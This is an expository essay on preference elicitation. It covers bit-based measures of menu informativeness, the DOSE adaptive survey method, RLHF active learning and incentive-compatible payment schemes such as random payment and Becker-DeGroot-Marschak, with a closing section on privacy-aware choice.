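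Measuring value in bits also assumes a particular attitude to risk. A question with two equally likely answers is worth 1 bit, and one whose answers have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 is worth 0.81 bits. An observer who gains only by narrowing the possibilities down to a quarter would prefer the uneven question, because the even one always leaves half of them. Payró and Piermont don't think their principles can show that this observer is wrong.

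### Does it matter what other answers would have shown?

Identification separability is the least obvious of the three principles. Suppose an agent picks from {a,b,c,d}, and a coin toss decides how much the observer sees.

- *Design C.* On heads, the observer sees the exact pick. On tails, it sees only whether the pick was in {a,b} or in {c,d}.
- *Design D.* On heads, the observer sees the exact pick if it is a or b, and otherwise only that it was c or d. On tails, it sees the exact pick if it is c or d, and otherwise only that it was a or b.

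In both designs, the observer has a 50% chance of seeing exactly what the agent picks, whatever the choice is. Under Payró and Piermont's principle, the observer must therefore value the two designs equally.

A cautious observer might judge each side of the coin by the least informative answer it could produce. This observer prefers C, where heads guarantees an exact answer, to D, where neither side does. But if it learned that the pick was in {a,b}, or that it was in {c,d}, the two designs would offer it the same chances. The observer therefore prefers C beforehand, although it knows that it will be indifferent whichever of the two facts it learns. This inconsistency is a good reason to accept the principle for a single agent.

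The principle needs more care if one coin toss applies to a whole group. A researcher may want to compare people who like a or b with people who like c or d in equal detail. This is possible under C if the coin lands heads, but never under D. The researcher can still use the formula, but has to treat everyone's answers together as one finding. C and D then no longer have the same possible findings.

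### One question at a time

Identifying one of the six equally likely rankings of a, b and c takes log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits. The menu {a,b,c} supplies 1.585 of them. If the agent takes b, the remaining rankings are bac and bca, and a choice from {a,c} supplies the last bit. Two menus are enough whichever item the agent takes first.

An observer that has to fix the menus in advance doesn't know which pair will remain, so it needs all three pairs. An observer that adapts but starts with a pair also does worse. After the agent takes a from {a,b}, three rankings remain and no menu can split them evenly, so this observer needs a third question two times out of three.

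Always offering the menu with the highest immediate value can fail when the observer's aim is narrow. The two populations that no menu could tell apart are an example. One has the rankings abcd and badc, and the other has abdc and bacd. If an agent is equally likely to have any of these four rankings, and the observer wants to know only which population it comes from, no single menu helps, but the agent's choices from {a,b} and {c,d} together give the answer. An observer who valued menus by how many bits they provide about the whole ranking would have offered both.

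An observer can avoid this problem by valuing whole procedures. For agents that maximise expected utility, Payró and Piermont show informally that an adaptive procedure is equivalent to a single large menu, where the observer can't see what the agent would have done on the branches it didn't reach. Their formula therefore applies to procedures as well as menus. In practice there are far too many procedures to compare, so most methods look only one question ahead.

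The same reasoning applies to an observer who learns an agent's reward by placing walls on a grid and watching the path the agent takes. The observer should choose the layout where the rewards that fit the agent's past behaviour predict the most varied paths. If they all predict the same path, watching the agent take it won't help the observer tell them apart.

### When agents make mistakes

So far the agent has always chosen by its ranking. Suppose it now picks the wrong option from a pair 5% of the time. A pair then provides 0.71 bits instead of 1. If the agent has the same error rate with the menu of three, and is equally likely to pick either wrong option, that menu provides 1.25 bits, so it is still clearly better.

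The larger menu loses its advantage only if it causes enough extra mistakes. With a 5% error rate for pairs, the menu of three becomes less informative than a pair once its error rate passes about 18%. Errors that common are possible when options take effort to understand, as with the hardest gambles in Aguiar and colleagues' experiment.

Larger menus may also take longer to answer. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) recommends choosing the question and the person to ask that together give the most expected information per unit of cost. For an agent who makes no mistakes, the menu of three gives more bits per minute than a pair only if it takes less than 1.585 times as long.

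Mistakes also complicate structural invariance. An agent that maximises expected utility reveals the same preference by choosing from {a,b} as by choosing between a coin toss for a or c and a coin toss for b or c, because c is equally likely either way. But mixing in c halves the difference in expected utility between the options. Under the logit rule, an agent that picks the better option 73% of the time from {a,b} would do so only 62% of the time when choosing between the coin tosses. An observer should therefore treat the two menus as equally good only if mistakes are rare.

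### How DOSE chooses questions

In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) developed Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE), a method that takes mistakes into account. They used it to measure *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In their model, a gain of x dollars has utility x^ρ and a loss of x dollars has utility −λx^ρ. People are loss averse if λ is above 1 and *loss tolerant* if it is below 1. The exponent ρ captures attitudes to risk, and a third parameter, μ, measures how consistently someone chooses the option with the higher utility.

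The procedure has five steps:

1. List the possible combinations of λ, ρ and μ, and give each a prior probability. Chapman and colleagues treated all combinations within a wide range as equally likely.
2. List the questions available. Theirs offered a gamble with two equally likely outcomes or a sure amount.
3. For each question, use the logit rule to work out how likely each answer is under each combination, and calculate how much information the question should provide.
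4. Ask the question with the highest expected information.
5. Update the probabilities with Bayes's rule, then return to step 3. Stop after a set number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough.

If combination k has probability pₖ and leads to answer a with probability lₖ(a), the expected information is

the sum, over all k and a, of pₖ lₖ(a) log [lₖ(a) / (the overall probability of a)].

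A question scores highly if different combinations predict different answers. It scores zero if they all predict the same answer, or if they all predict that every answer is equally likely.

Suppose ρ and μ are both 1, and λ is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The observer can offer one of three bets, each with an even chance of winning or losing, and the agent can refuse.

| Bet | Accepts if λ = 1 | Accepts if λ = 2 | Expected bits |
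| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win $10 or lose $2 | 98% | 95% | 0.005 |
| Win $6 or lose $4 | 73% | 27% | 0.16 |
| Win $12 or lose $8 | 88% | 12% | 0.47 |

Nearly everyone accepts the $10 bet, so offering it reveals almost nothing about a person's preferences. The $12 bet doubles the stakes of the $6 bet, which makes mistakes less likely and nearly triples the information.

If the agent accepts the $12 bet, the probability that λ is 1 rises to 88%. If that was a slip and the agent refuses the same bet next time, the probability returns to 50%, and another refusal lowers it to 12%. A method that discarded λ = 2 after the first answer could never recover from the slip. The halving method for the price list has this weakness, because one early mistake leaves the observer searching the wrong half of the list from then on.

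### How much DOSE gains

Chapman and colleagues first tested DOSE on existing data from 120 students, each of whom had made 140 choices. They used DOSE to order the questions and fed it the students' actual answers. After 20 questions, its estimates differed by about 12% on average from those based on all 140, compared with 21–22% for questions in random order. Random questioning needed about 45 questions to match DOSE on loss aversion and 55 on risk aversion.

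They then simulated 10,000 people whose true parameters they knew, and compared DOSE with standard methods. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| Method | Loss aversion | Risk aversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 21% |
| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 15% |
| Two multiple price lists | 36% | 37% |
| One choice from six gambles | – | 35% |

The methods require different amounts of effort. A single choice from six gambles can provide at most 2.585 bits, while ten questions with two answers each could provide up to 10. The simulated people also followed the model that DOSE assumes, although DOSE's advantage was similar when it used the wrong utility function to select questions. In *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) again find that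 DOSE is about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, its estimates were also more stable over time and quicker to collect.

In that survey, Chapman and colleagues used ten DOSE questions about risk per person to estimate that 53% of Americans are loss tolerant and that the median λ is 0.98. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found values between 1.5 and 2.5. The method doesn't seem to explain the difference, because DOSE gave a median of 1.99 for 439 laboratory participants, most of them students.

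Studies that used price lists might have missed some of these people. In another survey, 37% of participants answered a pair of price lists so inconsistently that researchers couldn't calculate their λ. The researchers could calculate it for 70% of the people with the highest cognitive ability but only 50% of those with the lowest, who tend to be more loss tolerant. DOSE always produces an estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the prior when someone answers almost at random.

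Adaptive questioning makes the answers harder to analyse. DOSE offers very unfavourable bets only to people who have already accepted bad ones, so bets can look more popular in a simple graph as they get worse. The menus people see depend on their tastes, as on Wang's food delivery platform, but here the observer can correct for this because it knows the rule that assigned the questions. An agent that understands the rule may also answer falsely to get better offers later, which the next section discusses.

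### From product surveys to language models

Market researchers have long used adaptive questions in *conjoint analysis*, which estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product from their choices between whole products. If a buyer chooses a phone with longer battery life over an otherwise identical one that costs $40 less, the extra battery life is worth at least $40 to them, and the next pair can test a higher price. With many features, each answer rules out part of the space of possible values, and a good question splits the remaining region roughly in half by cutting across its longest axis.

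If buyers make mistakes, an answer shouldn't completely rule out part of the region. *Ellipsoidal Methods* replaces the region with a probability distribution, which it approximates with an ellipsoid, and shows how rules of thumb for choosing questions relate to a formal measure of efficiency. DOSE is similar but can use any choice model whose probabilities the observer can calculate. *Adaptive Preference Measurement with Unstructured Data* extends adaptive surveys to products described by photos and text instead of a list of features.

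Developers of language models face a similar problem on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of a language model's answers. Developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people prefer and guides the language model's training. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 method trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the same measure of expected information as DOSE.

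Some methods have a narrower target, which in Payró and Piermont's terms is a different τ. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare medical outcomes and picks the comparisons that reveal the most about a treatment's effect, rather than about the clinicians' preferences in general. Scheid and colleagues similarly propose varying menus to learn as much as possible about choices from one particular menu that nobody has offered yet.

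The results for language models are mixed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method trained on 200,000. But their method also updated the language model as the answers came in, while the standard method trained on a fixed set, so better questions may account for only part of the gain. They extrapolate to a thousandfold gain with a million comparisons.

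*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty-based selection with random selection for training models to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions, and found almost no improvement over random. Its training method updates the language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper suggests that modern models already produce such varied answers that random pairs are informative enough. This fits the theory, since choosing carefully helps only if some of the available questions are much better than others. In the example with three bets, a random choice would often waste a question on the $10 bet. If every bet had been worth about 0.4 bits, choosing at random would have worked almost as well as choosing carefully. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that many selection methods rely on simplified approximations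 of the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these are.

### Choices or written instructions

An observer could also skip the menus and ask people to describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches with 267 Americans. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems, and then made 13 new choices themselves. An AI agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Ellis and Huang gave the first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 language model, and the written instructions to another, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly.

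| What the AI agent received | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over written instructions is statistically significant but less than half a question out of 13. The new lotteries were also slight variations on the old ones, which probably helped the AI agent that had seen the earlier choices. Instructions might do better in unfamiliar situations.

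Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices, so text can carry the information. People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words, even with their earlier choices in front of them. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

Ellis and Huang also varied how many choices the AI agent saw. Two choices from harder questions were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions, but two from easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy from 65% to just 68%. Almost everyone answers such easy questions the same way, so, like the $10 bet, they reveal little about the individual. Ellis and Huang didn't adapt the questions to each person, so two choices might have been more informative with a method like DOSE.

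Choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of people and worse for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Choices helped most with people who departed from expected utility. For example, someone might take a smaller prize for certain over an 80% chance of a larger one, but then prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, so an agent that maximises expected utility would choose the same prize both times. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals per person. Each one lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by about 4.1 percentage points and of predictions from choices by 2.6.

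When people had to pick one of the two AI agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. An agent given both sources still has to decide which to follow when they conflict. In those cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time.

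## Getting truthful choices when choices are paid

DOSE and similar methods account for agents' mistakes but not for deliberate lies. Experimenters usually encourage honest answers by giving people what they choose, because someone who will receive an apple or a banana has a reason to take the one they like better. But payment can connect one choice to another, and then an agent may do best by taking things it doesn't want.

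### Paying for one choice at random

An article from Ohio State University illustrates the problem with two questions. Would you rather have an apple or a left shoe? Would you rather have a banana or a right shoe? A single shoe is useless, so almost everyone prefers the fruit. But if the experimenter hands over both chosen items, people can choose the left shoe and the right shoe and get a pair.

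Investments can combine in the same way. Someone who hates risk may prefer a treasury bill to any single stock. If the experimenter pays out on many such choices, this person might still take the stock every time, because a portfolio of different stocks can be fairly safe. The observer would then conclude that they like risk.

Paying for only one choice, picked at random, avoids this. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin after both answers:

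| Answers | Heads (first answer counts) | Tails (second answer counts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| apple, banana | apple | banana |
| apple, right shoe | apple | right shoe |
| left shoe, banana | left shoe | banana |
| left shoe, right shoe | left shoe | right shoe |

Nobody can end up with a pair of shoes. Someone who prefers fruit to a single shoe does at least as well by answering honestly as by answering any other way, however the coin lands.

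The method works for agents that satisfy *monotonicity*, meaning that they prefer one gamble to another if its prize is at least as good whatever the randomising device does, and sometimes better. The agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility or even know the odds, as long as it thinks that every question might count. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, prove that if an observer assumes only monotonicity, paying for one random choice is essentially the only scheme that guarantees honest answers. Paying for every choice also works if the agent's favourites from the separate menus make up the best bundle it could assemble, a condition that the shoe example violates.

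*Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2019) finds that some other payment schemes become truthful when the agent knows the odds, as it does with a fair coin, but that none of them is widely applicable.

Azrieli and colleagues discuss how monotonicity can fail when people dislike unknown odds. Suppose someone has no idea how likely rain is. One question offers a choice between $10 if it rains and a 45% chance of $10. Another offers a choice between $10 if it stays dry and a 45% chance of $10. Facing either question alone, this person takes the known 45%. If a coin toss decides which question counts, they can bet on rain in one and on dry weather in the other. The two bets again form a portfolio, with a 50% chance of $10, because one bet is sure to win and the coin is equally likely to pick either.

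### Price lists and selling prices

The multiple price list relies on random payment. Suppose Ella values a mug at $6.50, and a list offers her a choice between the mug and $1, the mug and $2, and so on up to $10. The experimenter draws one row at random and gives her what she chose on it. Ella does best by taking the mug on the first six rows and the money on the last four. Switching to money only at $9 could leave her with the mug instead of $7 or $8, while switching at $4 could leave her with $4, $5 or $6 instead of the mug.

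*Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) replaced the rows with a single number. In the *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method*, the experimenter gives Ella the mug and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it. A random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least her price, she sells the mug for the amount of the offer. Otherwise she keeps it.

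| Random offer | Ella asks $6.50 | Ella asks $9 | Ella asks $4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| under $4 | mug | mug | mug |
| from $4 to just under $6.50 | mug | mug | the offer |
| from $6.50 to just under $9 | the offer | mug | the offer |
| $9 or more | the offer | the offer | the offer |

Ella's asking price here determines only whether she sells the mug, not how much she receives, so asking for more doesn't raise her payment as it might if she were bargaining with a shopkeeper. If the mug is worth $6.50 to her, asking $9 may make her keep it when she could have sold it for more than $6.50, and asking $4 may make her sell it for less. Naming her true value is never worse and sometimes better, if she cares only about what she ends up with.

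The two methods are closely related, since stating a selling price amounts to answering every row of a very long price list. In *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, Healy (2020) recommends presenting the selling-price method as such a list, because experimenters who describe it as a kind of auction often find it hard to explain. In *Respondent evaluations of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak and multiple price list valuation mechanisms*, Asioli, Mignani and Alfnes (2021) compared the two methods by asking people how much they would pay for healthy snack bars. People found the price list easier to understand, but there was no significant difference in the values they gave or in how long they took to answer.

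### When the whole experiment is one lottery

The argument for honesty is weaker when the options are gambles. In 1986 Charles Holt objected that people might treat the whole experiment as a single lottery, multiplying the chance that a question counts by the probabilities in that question's gambles.

The person described earlier takes a smaller prize for certain over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefers the larger prize once both chances are divided by four. Suppose this person faces four questions, and one of them, picked at random, will count. The first offers $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, and the other three, for simplicity, pay nothing. Choosing the $30 then gives a 25% chance of $30, and choosing the gamble gives a 20% chance of $40. If this person multiplies the chances, they will choose the gamble, although they would have taken the $30 if the first question had been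 the only one.

*Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods* (Karni and Safra, 1987) applies a similar argument to selling prices. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. Karni and Safra prove that the usual experiments with selling prices reveal certainty equivalents if and only if the agent maximises expected utility.

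Karni and Safra studied a well-known puzzle called *preference reversal*. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price for the second. Their preferences seem to form a cycle, in which they prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to some sum of money, and that sum to the safer bet. Karni and Safra showed that the stated prices could mislead an observer even when the person's ranking is transitive.

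Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, therefore ran an experiment with no selling prices, in which people only chose between pairs of options. The same kind of cycle still appeared. Loomes and colleagues also cite a 1990 study by Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, in which reversals were common whether people answered hypothetically or had real incentives. The payment method may explain some reversals, but it can't explain all of them.

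The usual reply to Holt is that people don't multiply the chances to reduce a lottery over lotteries to a single set of odds. Monotonicity implies expected utility only for agents who do this, and is otherwise compatible with many departures from it. Someone who considers each question as if it were the only one, which economists call *isolation*, answers honestly whatever their attitude to risk.

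Uzi Segal showed in 1988 that even people who don't multiply the chances can name a false selling price if they think first about whether they will sell and only then about how much they will get. Describing the method as a list of separate choices, as Healy recommends, may discourage people from thinking this way.

Whether people isolate their choices seems to depend on how they see them:

- Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. This is what the example with four questions would predict, because the sure payment is no longer sure.
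- Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, found that random payment distorted choices when people saw all the rows together, but not when the rows appeared in random order on separate screens.
- Harrison and Swarthout (2014), in *Experimental Payment Protocols and the Bipolar Behaviorist*, found that estimates of people's attitudes to risk changed significantly with the payment method.

An observer who uses a price list for gambles should therefore show the rows separately, even though more people will then switch back and forth. The objection is weaker for mugs and snack bars, because choosing the option they prefer improves the overall lottery even for people who multiply the chances.

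### Which types an observer can pay agents to report

So far the observer has started with some menus and looked for a way to pay. The 2021 paper by Azrieli and colleagues starts instead with the types that the observer wants to tell apart. The agent reports its type, and its prize depends on the report and on a randomising device. The problem is to find the types for which some payment rule makes the truth strictly best for every agent, whatever it believes about the device. The truth has to be *strictly* best because under a flat fee an agent would do equally well by lying.

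Such a rule exists exactly when some list of menus defines the types, meaning that two agents have the same type if and only if they would choose the same option from every menu on the list.

If there is such a list, the observer can pay for one menu at random. Conversely, suppose that some payment rule works. When the device shows heads, the prizes that the agent could get by reporting different types form a menu. The truthful report must bring the agent its favourite prize from this menu, because otherwise an agent that felt almost certain of heads would lie. The same applies to every other outcome, so the payment rule works like a list of menus, one for each outcome, with one menu picked at random. Two agents with the same favourites on all these menus receive the same prizes when they tell the truth. If they had different types, neither would strictly prefer to report its own type, so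 they must have the same type.

This is why an observer can also pay agents to report the types it can learn from menus without learning anything more.

The result also shows why an observer can't simply ask agents whether a is their favourite of three options, a, b and c, and reward them according to their answer. An obvious rule gives a to those who say yes, and tosses a coin between b and c for those who say no. The truthful answer for an agent that ranks b first, a second and c last is no, but if it is very averse to risk, it may say yes to avoid any chance of getting c.

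### What known probabilities add

If the agent knows and trusts the probabilities, the observer can use a lottery to get truthful answers to some further questions about its preferences. For example, the observer can ask which of three options, a, b and c, the agent likes least, then give it one of the other two with equal probability. An agent that likes c least but names b exchanges a 50% chance of b for a 50% chance of c, which is worse whatever its attitude to risk. No list of menus would reveal the agent's least-liked option and nothing else.

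The scheme works only if the agent believes the chances are exactly equal. Suppose c is worth 100 to an agent, a is worth 1 and b is worth 0. If the agent truthfully names b, it expects 50.5 from a fair toss between a and c. If it suspects that the toss between b and c favours c by 52 to 48, it expects 52 from naming a, so it lies. This problem doesn't arise for types defined by menus, because paying for one random menu works whatever the agent thinks the odds are.

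Some types remain out of reach even with known probabilities. Suppose an observer wants to know only which of three options an agent ranks second. Consider three agents that maximise expected utility:

| Agent | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Ranks second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 1 | 0 | b |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 3 | b |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | c |

The third agent's utilities are the averages of the other two agents', so its expected utility from any lottery is the average of theirs. If both of the others do best by reporting b, the third does too, even though it ranks c second. In general, if two agents have the same type, every ranking that lies between theirs must also belong to that type. For the same reason, when there are only two types, an observer can pay agents to report them truthfully only if a single choice between two options separates them.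 Most axioms don't meet this condition, so an experimenter can't get truthful answers just by paying people to say whether they satisfy one.

This condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the types are {abc}, {bac, bca} and {cba, cab, acb}, which are three connected stretches of the ring of rankings. Going from the first type to the second swaps a and b, so the payment for the second type must give a lower chance of a. Going from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first, swaps only b and c. Azrieli and colleagues prove that the chance of a must stay the same in both of these steps. The chance of a for the first type would then have to be lower than itself, which is impossible.

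Azrieli and colleagues give a complete list of the types that become available with known probabilities and don't depend on the options' names, but nobody has a complete list without that second condition. For the types on their list, the observer divides the ranking into blocks of consecutive places and learns which options are in each block, but not their order within it. With four options, there are eight ways to do this, such as learning which two options rank above the other two. Without known probabilities, only four of the eight work: learning nothing, the first place, the first two places in order, or the whole ranking.

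### Lying now for better prices later

All these results assume that the agent's answer to one question doesn't change the other questions. An observer who chooses the most informative next menu breaks that assumption. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows what can go wrong even with two budgets.

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely an agent thinks rain is. A rain ticket pays $1 if it rains (state 1), and a dry ticket pays $1 if it doesn't (state 2). The agent cares only about its expected winnings. It faces two budgets, with $10 to spend on each, and a coin toss will decide which of its two purchases counts.

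On the first budget, both tickets cost $1. If the agent buys rain tickets, the observer infers that the agent thinks rain is more likely, and doubles the relative price of rain tickets to see how much more likely. If the agent buys dry tickets, the observer doubles the relative price of dry tickets instead. The two prices still add up to $2, so the more expensive ticket costs $1.33 and the cheaper one $0.67. With $10, the agent can buy 7.5 of the more expensive tickets or 15 of the cheaper ones.

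Suppose the agent assigns probability α₁ to rain and α₂ to dry weather, where α₁ is at most half of α₂.

- If the agent is honest, it buys 10 dry tickets. Dry tickets then become dearer, but it still prefers them, and buys 7.5. Its expected winnings are ½(10α₂ + 7.5α₂) = 8.75α₂.
- If it lies, it buys 10 rain tickets. Dry tickets then become cheaper, and it buys 15. Its expected winnings are ½(10α₁ + 15α₂) = 5α₁ + 7.5α₂.

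An agent gains by lying if 5α₁ > 1.25α₂, or equivalently α₁/α₂ > ¼. This includes any agent whose odds of rain to dry weather are between ¼ and ½.

Echenique and Prasad consider odds of rain only up to ½ to keep the calculation simple, but an agent can also gain by lying at higher odds. If the odds are between ½ and 1, an honest agent switches to the cheap rain tickets on the second budget and expects 5α₂ + 7.5α₁. Lying gives it 5α₁ + 7.5α₂, which is more whenever dry weather is likelier than rain. So an agent that puts the probability of rain between 20% and 50% has a reason to lie.

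For example, an agent that thinks the chance of rain is 30% expects to earn about $6.13 if it is honest and $6.75 if it lies. When it lies, it buys rain tickets at equal prices and dry tickets when rain tickets cost twice as much. These two purchases look consistent, and the observer concludes that the agent puts the chance of rain between 50% and 67%.

Random payment discourages this lie but doesn't prevent it. If the observer paid only for the second purchase, every agent that thought dry weather more likely would lie in its first answer, because it would lose nothing by doing so.

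Agents can exploit the procedure only if they understand it. *I Choose For You* (2026), an experiment on choosing for other people, acknowledges that participants could use their first answer to influence later choices, and relies on the assumption that they treat each question separately. That assumption may be reasonable for people who don't know how the questions are linked. But experimental economists have a rule against deceiving participants and usually tell them as much as possible about the design.

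### Correcting a predictable lie

Price lists raise the same problem when the observer tries to ask fewer questions. Suppose an observer offers a lottery against rising sums, stops as soon as the agent takes the money, and then pays out the agent's choice on one of the questions asked so far. An agent that values the lottery at $4 gains nothing by stopping at $4, since it gets either $4 or a lottery worth $4. If it waits until $5, it has some chance of getting $5 and otherwise still gets the lottery. Every agent therefore has a reason to keep choosing the lottery even after the sum offered exceeds what the lottery is worth to it.

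The observer may be able to infer an agent's true value from how long it waits if agents that value the lottery more also wait longer. Echenique and Prasad prove that this is possible if the chance of receiving the final sum falls steeply enough as the sum rises. An agent whose true value is one of the sums on the list then waits exactly one step too long, because the chance it would lose by waiting further outweighs the extra money. The observer can therefore correct the agent's false answers. For agents with values between the listed sums, the observer can narrow the value to a range of two steps.

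The ordinary rule gives every question asked an equal chance of being paid, but this chance doesn't fall fast enough as more questions are asked to stop agents from waiting for larger sums. Suppose that x dollars have a utility of √x, and the lottery pays $10 or nothing with equal chances, so it is worth $2.50 to the agent. If the sums rise in small equal steps, the benefit of waiting until x is proportional to (√x − √2.5)/x, which grows until x reaches $10. Agents that are less averse to risk would also wait until $10, so the observer couldn't tell them apart.

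The proof requires a much steeper fall. With ten steps, the chance of receiving the final sum must fall more than twentyfold with each step, so an agent that stops at the fifth sum has less than a 1 in 160,000 chance of getting it. People may not think hard about a decision that matters so rarely.

Raising the sum step by step is also slow. To find the agent's value to within ε, the steps can't be larger than ε/2, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a range of $10 and an error of 10 cents, the observer may need 200 questions.

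### Paying by the final answer

Repeatedly halving the range is much faster, but paying out on a randomly chosen question again gives the agent a reason to lie. Suppose the possible sums are $1 to $7 and the agent values the lottery at $3.

| | First question | Second question | Third question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest agent | offered $4, takes it | offered $2, takes the lottery | offered $3, takes it |
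| Agent that pretends its value is $5 | offered $4, takes the lottery | offered $6, takes it | offered $5, takes it |

The honest agent gets $4 a third of the time and otherwise something worth $3, while the liar has equal chances of getting $6, $5 or a lottery worth $3. Always paying for the last question would be even worse, because the agent could refuse every sum until the observer offered $7.

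Echenique and Prasad solve this by making the payment depend only on the value the agent's answers finally imply. The observer pays that sum with the same steeply falling chance as before, and otherwise gives the agent the lottery. The agent can no longer gain by steering the search past attractive offers. It faces the same decision as on the rising list, so it still overstates its value by about a step, and the observer corrects for this as before. The number of questions now grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of 10 cents in $10, eight questions are enough.

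An observer can also remove the distortion altogether by drawing the row that will count before asking anything. The agent's answers then determine what it gets on that row but can't change which row it is. This is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method with the selling price found by halving, so honesty is best for the same reason as before. Johnson, Baillon and colleagues (2015) also fix the paid question in advance in their *Prince* incentive system, which they designed partly to avoid strategic behaviour in adaptive experiments.

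The method works easily for a price list because one number determines the choice in every row. For a survey like DOSE, the observer would have to predict answers to questions it never asked from its estimate of the agent's preferences, and the agent might receive something it would have refused.

### Learning beliefs without inviting lies

Echenique and Prasad also give a method for learning the probabilities an agent assigns to several possible states, such as rain, snow and sunshine. The observer pays the agent for its choice on the last question, but the options are designed so that the agent gains almost nothing by using its answers to influence which questions come next.

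Each option corresponds to a possible belief. The payment in each state is the probability that the belief gives to that state, divided by the square root of the sum of all its squared probabilities. This is the *spherical scoring rule*. With only rain and dry weather, and payments multiplied by $10, an agent that thinks the chance of rain is 30% would value three of the options as follows:

| Option for the belief that rain has a probability of | Pays if it rains | Pays if it stays dry | Expected payment |
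| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1.10 | $9.94 | $7.29 |
| 30% | $3.94 | $9.19 | $7.62 |
| 50% | $7.07 | $7.07 | $7.07 |

The agent most prefers the option that corresponds to its own belief. Between any two options, it prefers the one whose belief forms a smaller angle with its own when both are treated as vectors. This holds for any number of states.

The observer starts with all possible beliefs. In each round, it picks two that fit the answers so far, offers the agent the corresponding options, and discards the beliefs that the answer contradicts. If the agent is honest, only beliefs very close to its own are left after enough rounds. In the last round, the observer offers the agent two options that are almost as good as the best possible, so no lie could have gained the agent much. An agent that pretended to have a very different belief would end up with a worse pair.

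With n states, and an error of at most ε in the probability of any event, the number of questions grows roughly as n^(3/2) log n × log(n/ε). Finding each state's probability separately by halving takes on the order of n log(n/ε) questions, so getting honest answers takes about √n log n times as many. Offering an option for every belief on a fine grid, and always keeping the agent's favourite so far, would remove every reason to lie, but the number of questions would grow exponentially with the number of states.

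The method assumes that the agent values a dollar equally in every state and cares only about expected winnings, so an observer using it would misjudge Carla's beliefs, as with the earlier bets on rain.

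## Agents who care what their choices reveal

Paying for one choice at random gives people a reason to take the prize they like best, but that may not be enough if they also care what the observer concludes. Someone who likes a radical political blog may click on a moderate one because a company is tracking the clicks. Cummings (2017) notes in *The Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* that people whose choices may have later consequences might try to reveal less about themselves, or to reveal something more favourable.

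### Choosing an option and an inference

Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, study an agent that wants to reveal less. Their agent, Alice, knows that someone is watching her. If she takes x from a menu, she expects the observer to draw the usual conclusion that she prefers x to everything else on it.

Alice therefore ranks pairs (x, B), where x is the option she gets and B is the set of comparisons the observer infers. Taking a from {a,b,c} gives her (a, {a over b, a over c}), and taking b gives her (b, {b over a, b over c}). She takes the option whose pair she ranks highest.

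In lecture notes with the same title, Cummings (2014) describes a shop that sells a disposable camera (a), a simple digital one (b) and an advanced one (c) at the same price. Alice dislikes new technology and ranks them a, b, c from best to worst. She takes a from {a,b}, but when the shop adds c she takes b, because it would embarrass her if the observer thought she preferred a disposable camera to the advanced one. Her choices violate the weak axiom, but they fit a consistent ranking of pairs, each made up of a camera and what choosing it reveals.

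Cummings and colleagues first assume only that Alice's privacy preferences are *monotone*, meaning that whichever option she gets, she would rather reveal less. In symbols, she prefers (x, B) to (x, B′) whenever B′ contains everything in B and more. They prove that any choices she makes fit some monotone preference.

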